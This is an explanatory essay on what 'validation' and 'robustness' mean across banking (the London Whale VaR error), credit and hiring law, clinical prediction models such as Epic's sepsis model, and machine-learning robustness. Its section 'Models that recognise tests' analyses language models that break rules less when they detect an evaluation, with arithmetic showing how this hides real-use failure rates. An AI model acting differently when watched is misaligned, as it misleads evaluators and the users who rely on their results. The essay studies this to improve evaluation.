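A replacement model was already under review. The task force found that its developer had never built a VaR model before and that he reported to a trader. On 23 January the trader told him by email to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers, according to the extract from the task force report in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force saw some evidence that the reviewers sped up their work as a result.

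The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model at the end of January. The office's VaR then fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and made room for more trading. The group had asked for only limited back-testing and had not analysed the results sufficiently. It also did not compare the two models' figures, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate.

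The reviewers knew that staff had to run the model by copying and pasting data between Excel spreadsheets, which was a serious weakness. The approval came with an action plan to automate the process, but the office never did. The developer ran the model himself, and the task force found frequent, poorly controlled changes to formulas and code.

A formula error came to light later. The spreadsheet was supposed to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct result is 4/102, or 3.9%, while the spreadsheet gives 4/204, or about 2.0%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every movement the formula calculated. The task force concluded that the error probably lowered the reported VaR. It may not explain the whole fall, because the new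 model also differed from the old one in other ways.

The published figures show a similar gap. The bank reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012, then restated it as $129 million under the old method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The figure for the first quarter of 2011 was $60 million under both methods, so a reviewer who compared the two models only on that quarter would have seen no difference.

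Back-testing might have exposed an error of this size fairly quickly. Suppose daily profits and losses follow a normal curve centred on zero. A correct VaR is then 1.645 standard deviations, and losses exceed it on 5% of days. If a model halves that threshold to 0.82 standard deviations, losses exceed it on about 20.5% of days. Over 60 trading days, the bank would see about 12 such losses instead of three. Real trading losses are less regular, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

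### Whether the word or the review failed

SR 11-7 had been in place for almost ten months when the group approved the model, and it already covered much of what went wrong. It called for "parallel outcomes analysis", in which a bank tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted model against actual results. It warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk, and that users are less likely to question a result that favours them. If reviewers found significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid the model's use, or allow it only "under very tight constraints", until the deficiencies were fixed.

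By that standard, the definition of validation was adequate, but the review was poorly conducted. The remedies also suggest this, since none involved a new meaning for "validation". According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a board committee accepted the substance of the task force's findings. It recommended more systematic reports to directors on significant model risk and model approval, and asked the board to clarify the capability, stature and independence it expected of risk staff.

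The vocabulary may still have contributed in a smaller way. When a bank records a model as "approved", staff who apply the risk limits can use its figures without knowing whether the reviewers were under pressure or which parts of the action plan are unfinished.

Orrick lists parallel outcomes analysis and process verification among the topics that the agencies' new guidance no longer covers in detail. Those two checks would have been among the most useful in London. Reviewers will probably find it harder to insist on them without the detailed text when a trading desk is in a hurry. But JPMorgan Chase had that text and did not follow it, so detailed guidance was not enough on its own.

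### Validation of credit scores under Regulation B

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits US lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It puts scoring systems in a special category if they are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". To qualify, a system must meet four conditions:

- its data come from an empirical comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period
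- its developers built it to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests
- they developed and validated it using accepted statistical principles and methodology
- the lender periodically revalidates it, and adjusts it as necessary to maintain its predictive ability.

Validation here means showing statistically that the system separates good credit risks from bad ones. The regulation doesn't set how often a lender must revalidate. The official commentary suggests that a lender could compare delinquency rates across score bands, or check whether recent applicants still resemble those it used to validate the system.

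A lender may buy a qualifying system from someone else. If the lender cannot at first validate the system on its own credit experience, it must do so once it has enough experience. A system that fails this validation no longer qualifies for that lender, even if it still qualifies for others.

A lender may keep using a system that does not qualify, but the law then treats it as a "judgmental" system, which limits how the lender can use age. In a qualifying system, age can be a predictive factor as long as applicants aged 62 or over do not receive a negative value for it. In a judgmental system, the lender can consider age only to determine some pertinent element of creditworthiness, such as whether an applicant's income will continue until the loan is repaid. If one of the invented lender's 40 facts is the applicant's age, the model's legality may depend on whether the lender has kept revalidating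 it.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to other parts of Regulation B, including liability for disparate impact, but not to these conditions. Disparate-impact liability arises when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

A model can pass a bank's review and still fail this test. Suppose the lender introduces a new type of loan and has no repayment records for it. Experienced credit officers use economic reasoning to build a scorecard that awards points for the applicant's age, among other things. Independent reviewers examine the logic, compare the scorecard with an outside model, limit its use to small loans and arrange close monitoring. SR 26-2 allows for models that rely on expert judgement, so this could be a sound validation. But Regulation B treats the scorecard as a judgmental system,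 because it wasn't derived from an empirical comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants. If the lender awards points for age as though the scorecard had passed the test, it may be breaking the law, and applicants it misjudges because of their age are harmed.

The reverse can happen because Regulation B does not specify who must validate a scoring system. The team that built the system could validate it every year, using accepted statistics and recent loans. The system could then meet all four conditions even if nobody outside the team had ever questioned its assumptions. Bank reviewers would find no effective challenge. Here the risk falls first on the bank, which may be relying on a mistake that the team has repeated each year.

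### Validation of hiring tests

Employment law relies on a different kind of evidence. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer whose selection method disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex may have to show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In 1978 four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which explain how to show this and call the process validation.

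Suppose the lender uses an online test to choose loan officers. If 120 of 400 men pass (30%) and 54 of 300 women pass (18%), the women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. Agencies following the guidelines generally regard a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, so the lender would need to validate the test or stop using it in this way.

The guidelines accept three types of evidence. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance. Content validation shows that the test is a representative sample of important parts of the job, as a typing test may be for a typist. Construct validation shows that the test measures a characteristic, such as attention to detail, that matters for doing the job well.

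For a criterion-related study, the lender might compare the test scores of 100 loan officers with later ratings of their work. Suppose the correlation is 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If scores and ratings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, which meets the guidelines' usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With only 30 officers, that figure would be about 18%, and the same correlation would not meet the standard.

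A test can have a statistically significant correlation of 0.25 with ratings and still account for only about 6% of the variation in them. The guidelines call for close review when a large study finds a low correlation and the test has a large adverse impact. Under the guidelines, employers should also look for alternatives that would serve them about equally well and exclude fewer people. Employers cannot rely on a vendor's reputation in place of evidence that the test is valid.

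Federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told staff to close most of its pending disparate-impact charges. The order did not change Title VII, which has included the job-relatedness test in its text since 1991, and workers can still sue. Agencies can withdraw the guidelines without Congress, but an employer would still have to defend a challenged test in court.

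A hiring model could also pass a bank's review and fail this test. Suppose the lender trains a model on past applications to predict which candidates its interviewers would recommend, with the stated purpose of saving them time. On new applications, its predictions match their recommendations 90% of the time. Reviewers confirm that the model performs as expected and is used only as intended. But it passes women at 60% of the men's rate, and nobody has checked whether the candidates interviewers favour do the job better, so the lender has no evidence that the model predicts job performance. The harm to rejected candidates appears in a bank's review of model risk mainly as the chance of a lawsuit.

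For the reverse case, suppose a bank's hiring exercise asks candidates to assess six loan files that closely match a loan officer's work. A careful study of the job supports the choice of files and the pass mark, so the exercise has good content validity. The software that marks it also predicts what share of those who pass will meet their first-year targets, and the bank uses this forecast to plan staffing. The software predicts 85%, but only 60% meet their targets. Reviewers would be right to reject the model for staffing forecasts. The exercise could still be a lawful and fair way to choose loan officers, because its content validity does not depend on the forecast.

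## What a validated model has been shown to do

Whichever definition a firm uses, validating a model gives evidence of how it performed in particular conditions. People who rely on the model usually also want to know whether it describes the world correctly, or whether it will still work next year or in another town. Scientists have argued for decades over how much of this validation can show.

### Whether anyone can validate a model of the world

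In the 1980s the US Department of Energy was studying whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste, and it relied partly on computer models. It defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can determine this. They use "verification" to mean proving a model true, which is far more than the engineer's check against a specification. Their argument runs as follows:

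1. People can prove a claim true only in a closed system, where they have established every component independently and know it to be correct.
2. Models of nature are never closed. Modellers know the inputs only partly, such as how easily water passes through each block of rock, and their measurements rest on further assumptions.
3. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the model's main idea or in any of those assumptions.
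4. If a prediction succeeds, a different model might have given the same output, or two errors might have cancelled out.
5. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is therefore a fallacy, which logicians call affirming the consequent. Someone who stays at home whenever it rains may also be at home on a sunny day.
6. Natural systems change, so a model that matches past data may still fail in future.

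They conclude that validation in this sense is impossible. Successful predictions only confirm a model by making it more probable, and confirmation is a matter of degree. They add that the same is no doubt true of many "artificial intelligence models".

Errors could cancel out at the invented lender too. Suppose its model estimates a 3% chance of default for each of 10,000 borrowers, half of whom applied at branches and half through brokers. The true rates are 2% for branch borrowers and 4% for broker borrowers. The model predicts 300 defaults and 300 occur, so it looks accurate. The lender then closes most of its branches, and brokers bring in 90% of the next 10,000 borrowers. The model still predicts 300 defaults, but 380 occur.

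Oreskes and colleagues also noted that some hydrologists split their data in two, tuned a model on one part and checked it on the other, much as machine learning developers do. The model usually failed the check and the hydrologists adjusted it further, so the second part of the data became part of the tuning. Oreskes and colleagues also cited a review of five groundwater models whose predictions hydrologists had compared with later events, and none of the five had been accurate.

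The usual reply is that a validated model need not be true. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) defines a validated model as one that is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements. The modeller must first state the purpose, the criteria and the context. A model can pass even if its account of causes is wrong, and it must be validated again if the context changes. Rykiel's definition is close to ISO's.

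Oreskes and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They noted that some Yucca Mountain modellers asked only for a model adequate for its purpose, complying with federal regulations, and that this left open whether the regulations were adequate. If a model cannot meet a criterion, someone may also replace the criterion with an easier one. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable.

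Rykiel's reply rebuts the claim that validation is impossible, since neither an engineer nor a bank reviewer has to prove that a model is true. But a validation covers next year's borrowers only if they still belong to the context the modeller specified, and nobody can be sure of that when the model is tested.

### Performance that varies by place and time

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk and don't need to explain the disease, so it matters less that a model is hard to prove true. Even so, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no such model can ever be valid in general.

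Clinical researchers distinguish internal validation, which tests a model on the population used to develop it, from external validation, which uses new patients, usually from another period or hospital. A random split of one hospital's records provides only internal validation. Van Calster and colleagues argue that even a good external result describes performance only at a particular place and time, because patients and measurement methods vary between hospitals and over time. Machine learning researchers would call most of these differences distribution shift.

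A model's accuracy can vary widely between groups of patients. Researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, deaths came to about 65% of the number predicted, but the results varied so much between groups that the figure for a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189%.

A model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.78 on a random test set. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases from otherwise similar patients, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details, such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model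 seems to have relied heavily on these details, which may be related to fractures differently in another hospital.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated them in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model's AUC showed no systematic decline, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients (discrimination), not whether its estimates match actual rates (calibration).

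Lenders that use a fixed cut-off need well-calibrated estimates. If the invented lender's estimates became 2.7 times too high, as EuroSCORE's did, an applicant with a true default risk of 0.04 would get an estimate of about 0.11, and the lender would refuse her. A yearly check of AUC alone might not detect the problem.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing a model in many places, testing it locally before use and monitoring it afterwards. They question journals' demands for "an external validation" in every study of a new model, since researchers may then report only a favourable one. They accept that a good study can show a model's estimates were appropriate in the setting it covered. In practice this is close to Rykiel's position, and the remaining dispute is mostly about calling a model "validated" without saying where, when and for what. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models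 (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use.

### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

A model can also do well on a test that measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A psychologist who designs an anxiety test cannot compare its scores with anxiety itself, so she looks for indirect evidence. The scores should agree with those from other anxiety tests (convergent validity) and less with scores for something else, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity).

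AI researchers face the same problem when they use a benchmark to measure "reasoning" or "safety". For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well researchers deal with this problem in benchmarks for large language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers and answered the same questions about each.

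Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the share of papers with statistical comparisons is so low that this moderate disagreement would not change the overall conclusion. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review and anything published after 2024.

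*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) turns the idea into a calculation. In the simplest version, each benchmark score is the sum of an underlying ability, multiplied by a number called a loading, and an error. If two mathematics benchmarks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, with all quantities on a standard scale and independent errors, their scores should have a correlation of

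0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

A correlation near zero would suggest that the benchmarks do not measure the same ability. But if both also correlate at 0.56 with a vocabulary benchmark, the scores may reflect something more general, such as model size, and a developer could not fairly cite them as evidence of mathematical skill in particular.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US healthcare software company, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

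Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, and these were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

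In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained why its accuracy figure was lower than Epic's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Epic's figure measured how well the model predicted cases that clinicians recognised, while a hospital buying the model would want warning of cases that clinicians might miss. The Michigan study used different patients as well as a different definition, so it cannot show how much of the gap each explains.

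Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the model's accuracy in ranking patients was 62% with data from before the patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. A doctor who orders a culture already suspects an infection, so the model was probably picking up the doctor's suspicion. This is a form of data leakage, like the lender's field for debt collection calls. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different clinical workflows and reported benefits to patients.

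*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of the original model at other hospitals have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model beforehand. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

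| Health system | AUC | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | Patients above the cut-off who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, and its results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. It still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic's figures were therefore a much better guide to performance this time, but a hospital could not have used them to choose its cut-off for alerts. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used MetroHealth's cut-off of 35.

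The results also depend on what is counted. The AUCs in the table treat a whole visit as one case. When the researchers scored every 15-minute prediction on whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay, the AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.83. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. All these figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

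The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it. More than 100 were still using the original.

### Authorised devices without published clinical validation

In August 2024, researchers at the University of North Carolina published a study of AI medical devices in Nature Medicine. MedTech Dive reported that of the 521 devices the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2022, 226 (about 43%) lacked clinical validation data. Of the others, 144 were validated retrospectively, using existing records, and 148 prospectively, following patients from the start of a study. Only 22 devices had evidence from a randomised trial. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi, the first author, said in AuntMinnie's *Commercial AI devices lack clinical validation, study finds* that authorisation does not mean anyone has properly evaluated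 a device's effectiveness on real patient data.

The count does not show that the 226 devices work badly or that their makers never tested them. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's definition of validation does not require a study of patients, so the researchers' count could include devices that manufacturers had validated in FDA's sense.

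Later counts used different criteria. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, which found that 24% had no clinical performance study. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined all 1,357 devices on the market's official lists up to December 2025 and linked only 34 to registered trials. Three of those had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

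The share of devices found to lack evidence rises from 24% or 43% for clinical validation to almost all for trials of patient outcomes, mainly because the researchers looked for different things. Software can mark bleeding on a brain scan accurately without improving anyone's chance of survival, perhaps because doctors would have seen the bleeding anyway. A hospital that expects better outcomes therefore needs a study of outcomes, even if a study has given good evidence that the device is accurate. Abulibdeh and colleagues probably missed some trials, since they relied on links in FDA's published summaries and on automated searches. FDA also holds safety information that it doesn't publish. Even so, few hospitals can check for themselves whether one of these devices helps patients.

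### Internal and external validity in the EU's code

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers models that can perform many different tasks. Its safety and security chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is for providers of the most capable models. Under this chapter, evaluations should have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, terms borrowed from experimental science. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, included the same three standards in framework text that corresponds to the code.

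An evaluation has internal validity if its result is sound for the test itself. Internal validity can be reduced by a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong, or by test questions that were in the model's training data. External validity is the extent to which the result also holds outside the test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may improve both, including for studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

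The code's terms "internal validity" and "external validity" are easy to confuse with the internal and external validation of clinical models. Suppose a vendor tests a sepsis model at 20 new hospitals, but the records include treatments that doctors began after making the diagnosis. Clinical researchers would call this an external validation because the patients are new. Under the code's terms, the test would have poor internal validity because the treatments reveal the diagnosis. If an assessor accepted "external validation" as proof of external validity, hospitals could get a model that gives no useful warning.

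### Models that recognise tests

External validity depends on a model behaving in use as it did in the test. The lender's default model gives the same estimate for the same 40 facts, whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model responds to everything in its input, and tests often contain clues that it is being tested, such as invented company names or an unusually convenient opportunity to break a rule. If these clues affect its behaviour, testers may see better behaviour than users will.

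Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 10% of cases otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. The testers will observe a rate of

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%.

If real use contains none of the clues, the rate there will be 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 10%. If a newer model recognised 95% of tests but was otherwise identical, its observed rate would fall to 1.45%. It would look safer, although it would behave the same in real use.

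In 2026, developers' system cards (the reports published with new models) and government evaluators described newer models that showed more signs of recognising tests. A better test result can therefore come from safer behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Signs of recognition do not prove that the models behave worse in use, because a model may produce text calling a scenario artificial and then act as it would have anyway. Evaluators can try to separate the two causes by removing clues that a scenario is a test and rerunning the test, or by building tests from records of real use. If the model breaks rules more often without the clues, the original result was too favourable.

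## Robustness in machine learning research

Machine learning researchers call a model robust if its performance or output stays acceptable when test conditions change in a specified way. The changes they study range from a few altered pixels to a new population of patients. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats robustness as "a collection of related capabilities". Each capability's definition must specify a set of allowed changes and a loss, which is a number that measures how bad an error is.

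Robustness has an older meaning in statistics. In the 1960s Peter Huber began developing a theory of estimators (procedures for calculating a quantity from data) that still work when a few data points are badly wrong or an assumption is slightly false. Suppose five borrowers earn €30,000, €32,000, €35,000, €38,000 and €40,000. The mean and the median are both €35,000. If a clerk types €400,000 instead of €40,000, the mean rises to €107,000 but the median stays at €35,000, so the median is the robust estimator.

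Huber was concerned with errors in the data behind an estimate, while most machine learning research on robustness is about how changed inputs affect a trained model. The invented lender could use a training method that tolerates typing errors in its records of past loans and still get a model that misjudges a new applicant because of one small typing error in her form.

### Three ways to measure loss

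For a model *f* and a case with inputs *x*, let *y* be the true outcome and L(f(x), y) the loss. For the lender, the loss could be 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Let P be the distribution of cases, meaning how often each kind of applicant turns up. The ordinary expected loss is

R(f) = E_P [ L(f(x), y) ],

where E_P means the average over cases drawn from P. With a loss of 0 or 1, this is the error rate, and a test set estimates it.

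The worst-case loss adds a set S of allowed changes. If δ is one such change, then

R_S(f) = E_P [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

For each case, the researcher finds the allowed change that causes the largest loss and counts that loss. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) describes the step from ordinary to robust learning as simply replacing the error with its maximum over a set S of changes chosen in advance. Suppose S lets an applicant's stated income be wrong by up to €200. An applicant who would repay has an estimated default probability of 0.079, so the lender approves her. If stating €200 less would raise the estimate to 0.081 and lead the lender to reject her, her case counts as an error, even though she stated her income correctly. S normally includes making no change, in which case the worst-case loss is at least as high as the ordinary loss.

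The loss under distribution shift keeps the formula for the ordinary loss but averages over a different distribution Q, such as applicants during a recession:

R_Q(f) = E_Q [ L(f(x), y) ].

Here, the mix of applicants changes, or the relationship between their circumstances and default does. The loss may rise or fall, because nobody picks the most harmful change for each applicant. Researchers sometimes combine the two ideas by looking for the distribution Q with the highest loss among all distributions close to P.

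Researchers usually measure adversarial robustness by worst-case loss. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) distinguish it from non-adversarial robustness, which covers distribution shift and random noise. They match only non-adversarial robustness to the Act's robustness clause. A model can itself cause distribution shift. For example, if a film recommendation system changes what people like to watch, it also changes the data it will receive later.

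None of the formulas specifies how much loss is acceptable. If the lender's model makes 10% wrong decisions in normal times and 12% in a recession, someone who tolerates three extra percentage points of error would call it robust to the recession, but someone who tolerates only one would not. Researchers must also choose which changes to consider. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption "an ill-posed problem", which is why researchers use benchmarks with fixed lists of corruptions.

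The worst-case formula also assumes that the right answer stays the same after the change. This assumption suits a misstated income. But if the applicant's income really falls, she may no longer be able to repay, in which case the model should refuse her. A second version of worst-case loss, also used by theorists, compares the model's answer with the correct answer for the changed case. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the choice between the two versions depends on the problem. Ordinary learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any distribution of cases, but learning algorithms cannot have such guarantees under the second version.

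### One classifier, two answers

Suppose a classifier accepts or rejects photographs of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies every brightness by a weight of 0.01, adds the results and subtracts a constant to get a score. It accepts a photograph if the score is above 0. One photograph has a score of 1.

The Euclidean size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. For a linear classifier like this one, the smallest Euclidean change that flips the decision is the score divided by the Euclidean size of the weights:

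1 / √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1 / 1 = 1.

If instead the brightness of every pixel can change by up to the same amount *t*, the most harmful change is to darken them all by *t*. This lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × *t* = 100*t*, so a *t* of 0.01 is enough to flip the decision.

On this photograph, the classifier is therefore robust to Euclidean changes of 0.5, which leave a score of at least 0.5, but not to changes of 0.02 in every pixel, which can cut the score to −1. A slightly darker room could have that effect without any attacker. A developer who tested Euclidean changes and a user who worries about lighting could therefore disagree about whether this classifier is "robust to small changes".

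The results are consistent because darkening 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each is a Euclidean change of √10,000 × 0.02 = 2, well outside the limit of 0.5. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) also uses the square root of the number of inputs to put the two kinds of limit on a comparable scale. A Euclidean guarantee may offer little protection against changes to every pixel, since a guarantee of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.5/100 = 0.005 per pixel when all pixels change by the same amount.

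Two models can also get the same result on a Euclidean test but differ greatly in their robustness to other changes. Suppose a second classifier gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest, and its score for the photograph is also 1. The smallest Euclidean change that flips its decision is 1, the same as for the first classifier. But if every pixel may change by up to the same amount, that amount must be at least 1 to flip the second classifier's decision, compared with 0.01 for the first, so the second is 100 times as robust to such changes.

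### Attacks and certificates

A neural network with millions of parameters has no such simple formula, so researchers estimate its worst-case loss in two main ways. The first is to attack the network with a program that searches for a harmful change within the limit, usually by making many small adjustments that each increase the loss. If the search succeeds, the model is not robust on that case. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might succeed, so accuracy under attack can be higher than the true worst-case accuracy but not lower.

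Researchers also use attacks to improve models. In adversarial training, developers include deliberately changed inputs in the training data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this increases robustness but does not guarantee it, because developers can only measure robustness against attacks they know.

The second way is to prove that no change within a limit can alter the decision, a proof called a certificate. One approach bounds how fast the model's score can change. If a Euclidean change of size *r* never moves the score by more than K × *r*, where K is called a Lipschitz constant, then no change smaller than *m*/K can alter the decision for a case with score *m*. For the photograph classifier, K is 1 and the certified distance is 1/1 = 1, which exactly matches the model's real robustness. For deep networks, the bound on K may be much too high, which makes the certified distance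 smaller than the model's real robustness.

Randomised smoothing, by contrast, works with almost any classifier. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and takes the majority vote. The vote of this new, smoothed classifier is certain to hold for Euclidean changes smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input, *p* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning decision, and Φ⁻¹(p) converts that probability into standard deviations on a normal curve. If σ is 0.5, about 97.7% of noisy copies of the photograph keep a score above 0. That corresponds to two standard deviations, so the certified distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, as before.

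In practice the program has to estimate *p* from a sample, and an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), researchers typically keep the rate of such errors below 0.1%, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image. At 0.1%, a million checks could yield up to about 1,000 false certificates. *LipNeXt* calls even this unacceptable for security-critical uses.

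A certificate covers only the type of change it is defined for. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a Euclidean certificate for its method but uses attacks to test changes limited per pixel, and leaves tighter certificates for those changes to future work. Researchers can convert a Euclidean guarantee into a per-pixel one, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that this has given some of the best per-pixel results. But the conversion shrinks the guarantee, from 0.5 to 0.005 for the photograph.

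Guarantees also become rarer as the allowed change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods under a limit on the sum of the changes to all values in an image. One earlier method certified correct answers for 69.8% of images when the limit was 0.5, but only 29.2% when it was 3. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a program tried to certify a classifier on 100 images against shear, a slanting distortion. It succeeded on 76 images at a strength of 0.1 and on 4 at 0.2. The program had only 20 minutes per image, so the classifier may also have been robust on some of the other 96.

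The shear test was an attempt to certify robustness to a more realistic shift. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a similar competition problem and says that researchers study such shifts less than changes with a simple size limit. In that problem, a second neural network generates the distorted images, so a proof covers only the distortions that this network can produce.

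A robustness certificate guarantees that a decision is stable, but not that it is correct. A classifier that accepted every photograph would be certified against changes of any size, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of cases where the model's decision is both certified and correct.

Even a correct proof may not apply to the software in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between a proof about a network's exact mathematical output and one about what a computer produces after rounding, which depends on details such as the order in which the machine adds numbers. They built networks whose behavior changes with these details and used them to mislead every verification program they tested. Because they built these networks deliberately, the result is stronger evidence of a risk from untrusted suppliers than from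 ordinary rounding errors. No proof about the lender's model would detect a data feed that supplies monthly instead of annual income.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

An early large test found little evidence that robustness to one kind of change usually brings robustness to others. If it did, these distinctions would matter less in practice. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classification models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes added to existing photographs. Others were natural and used unaltered photographs from new sources.

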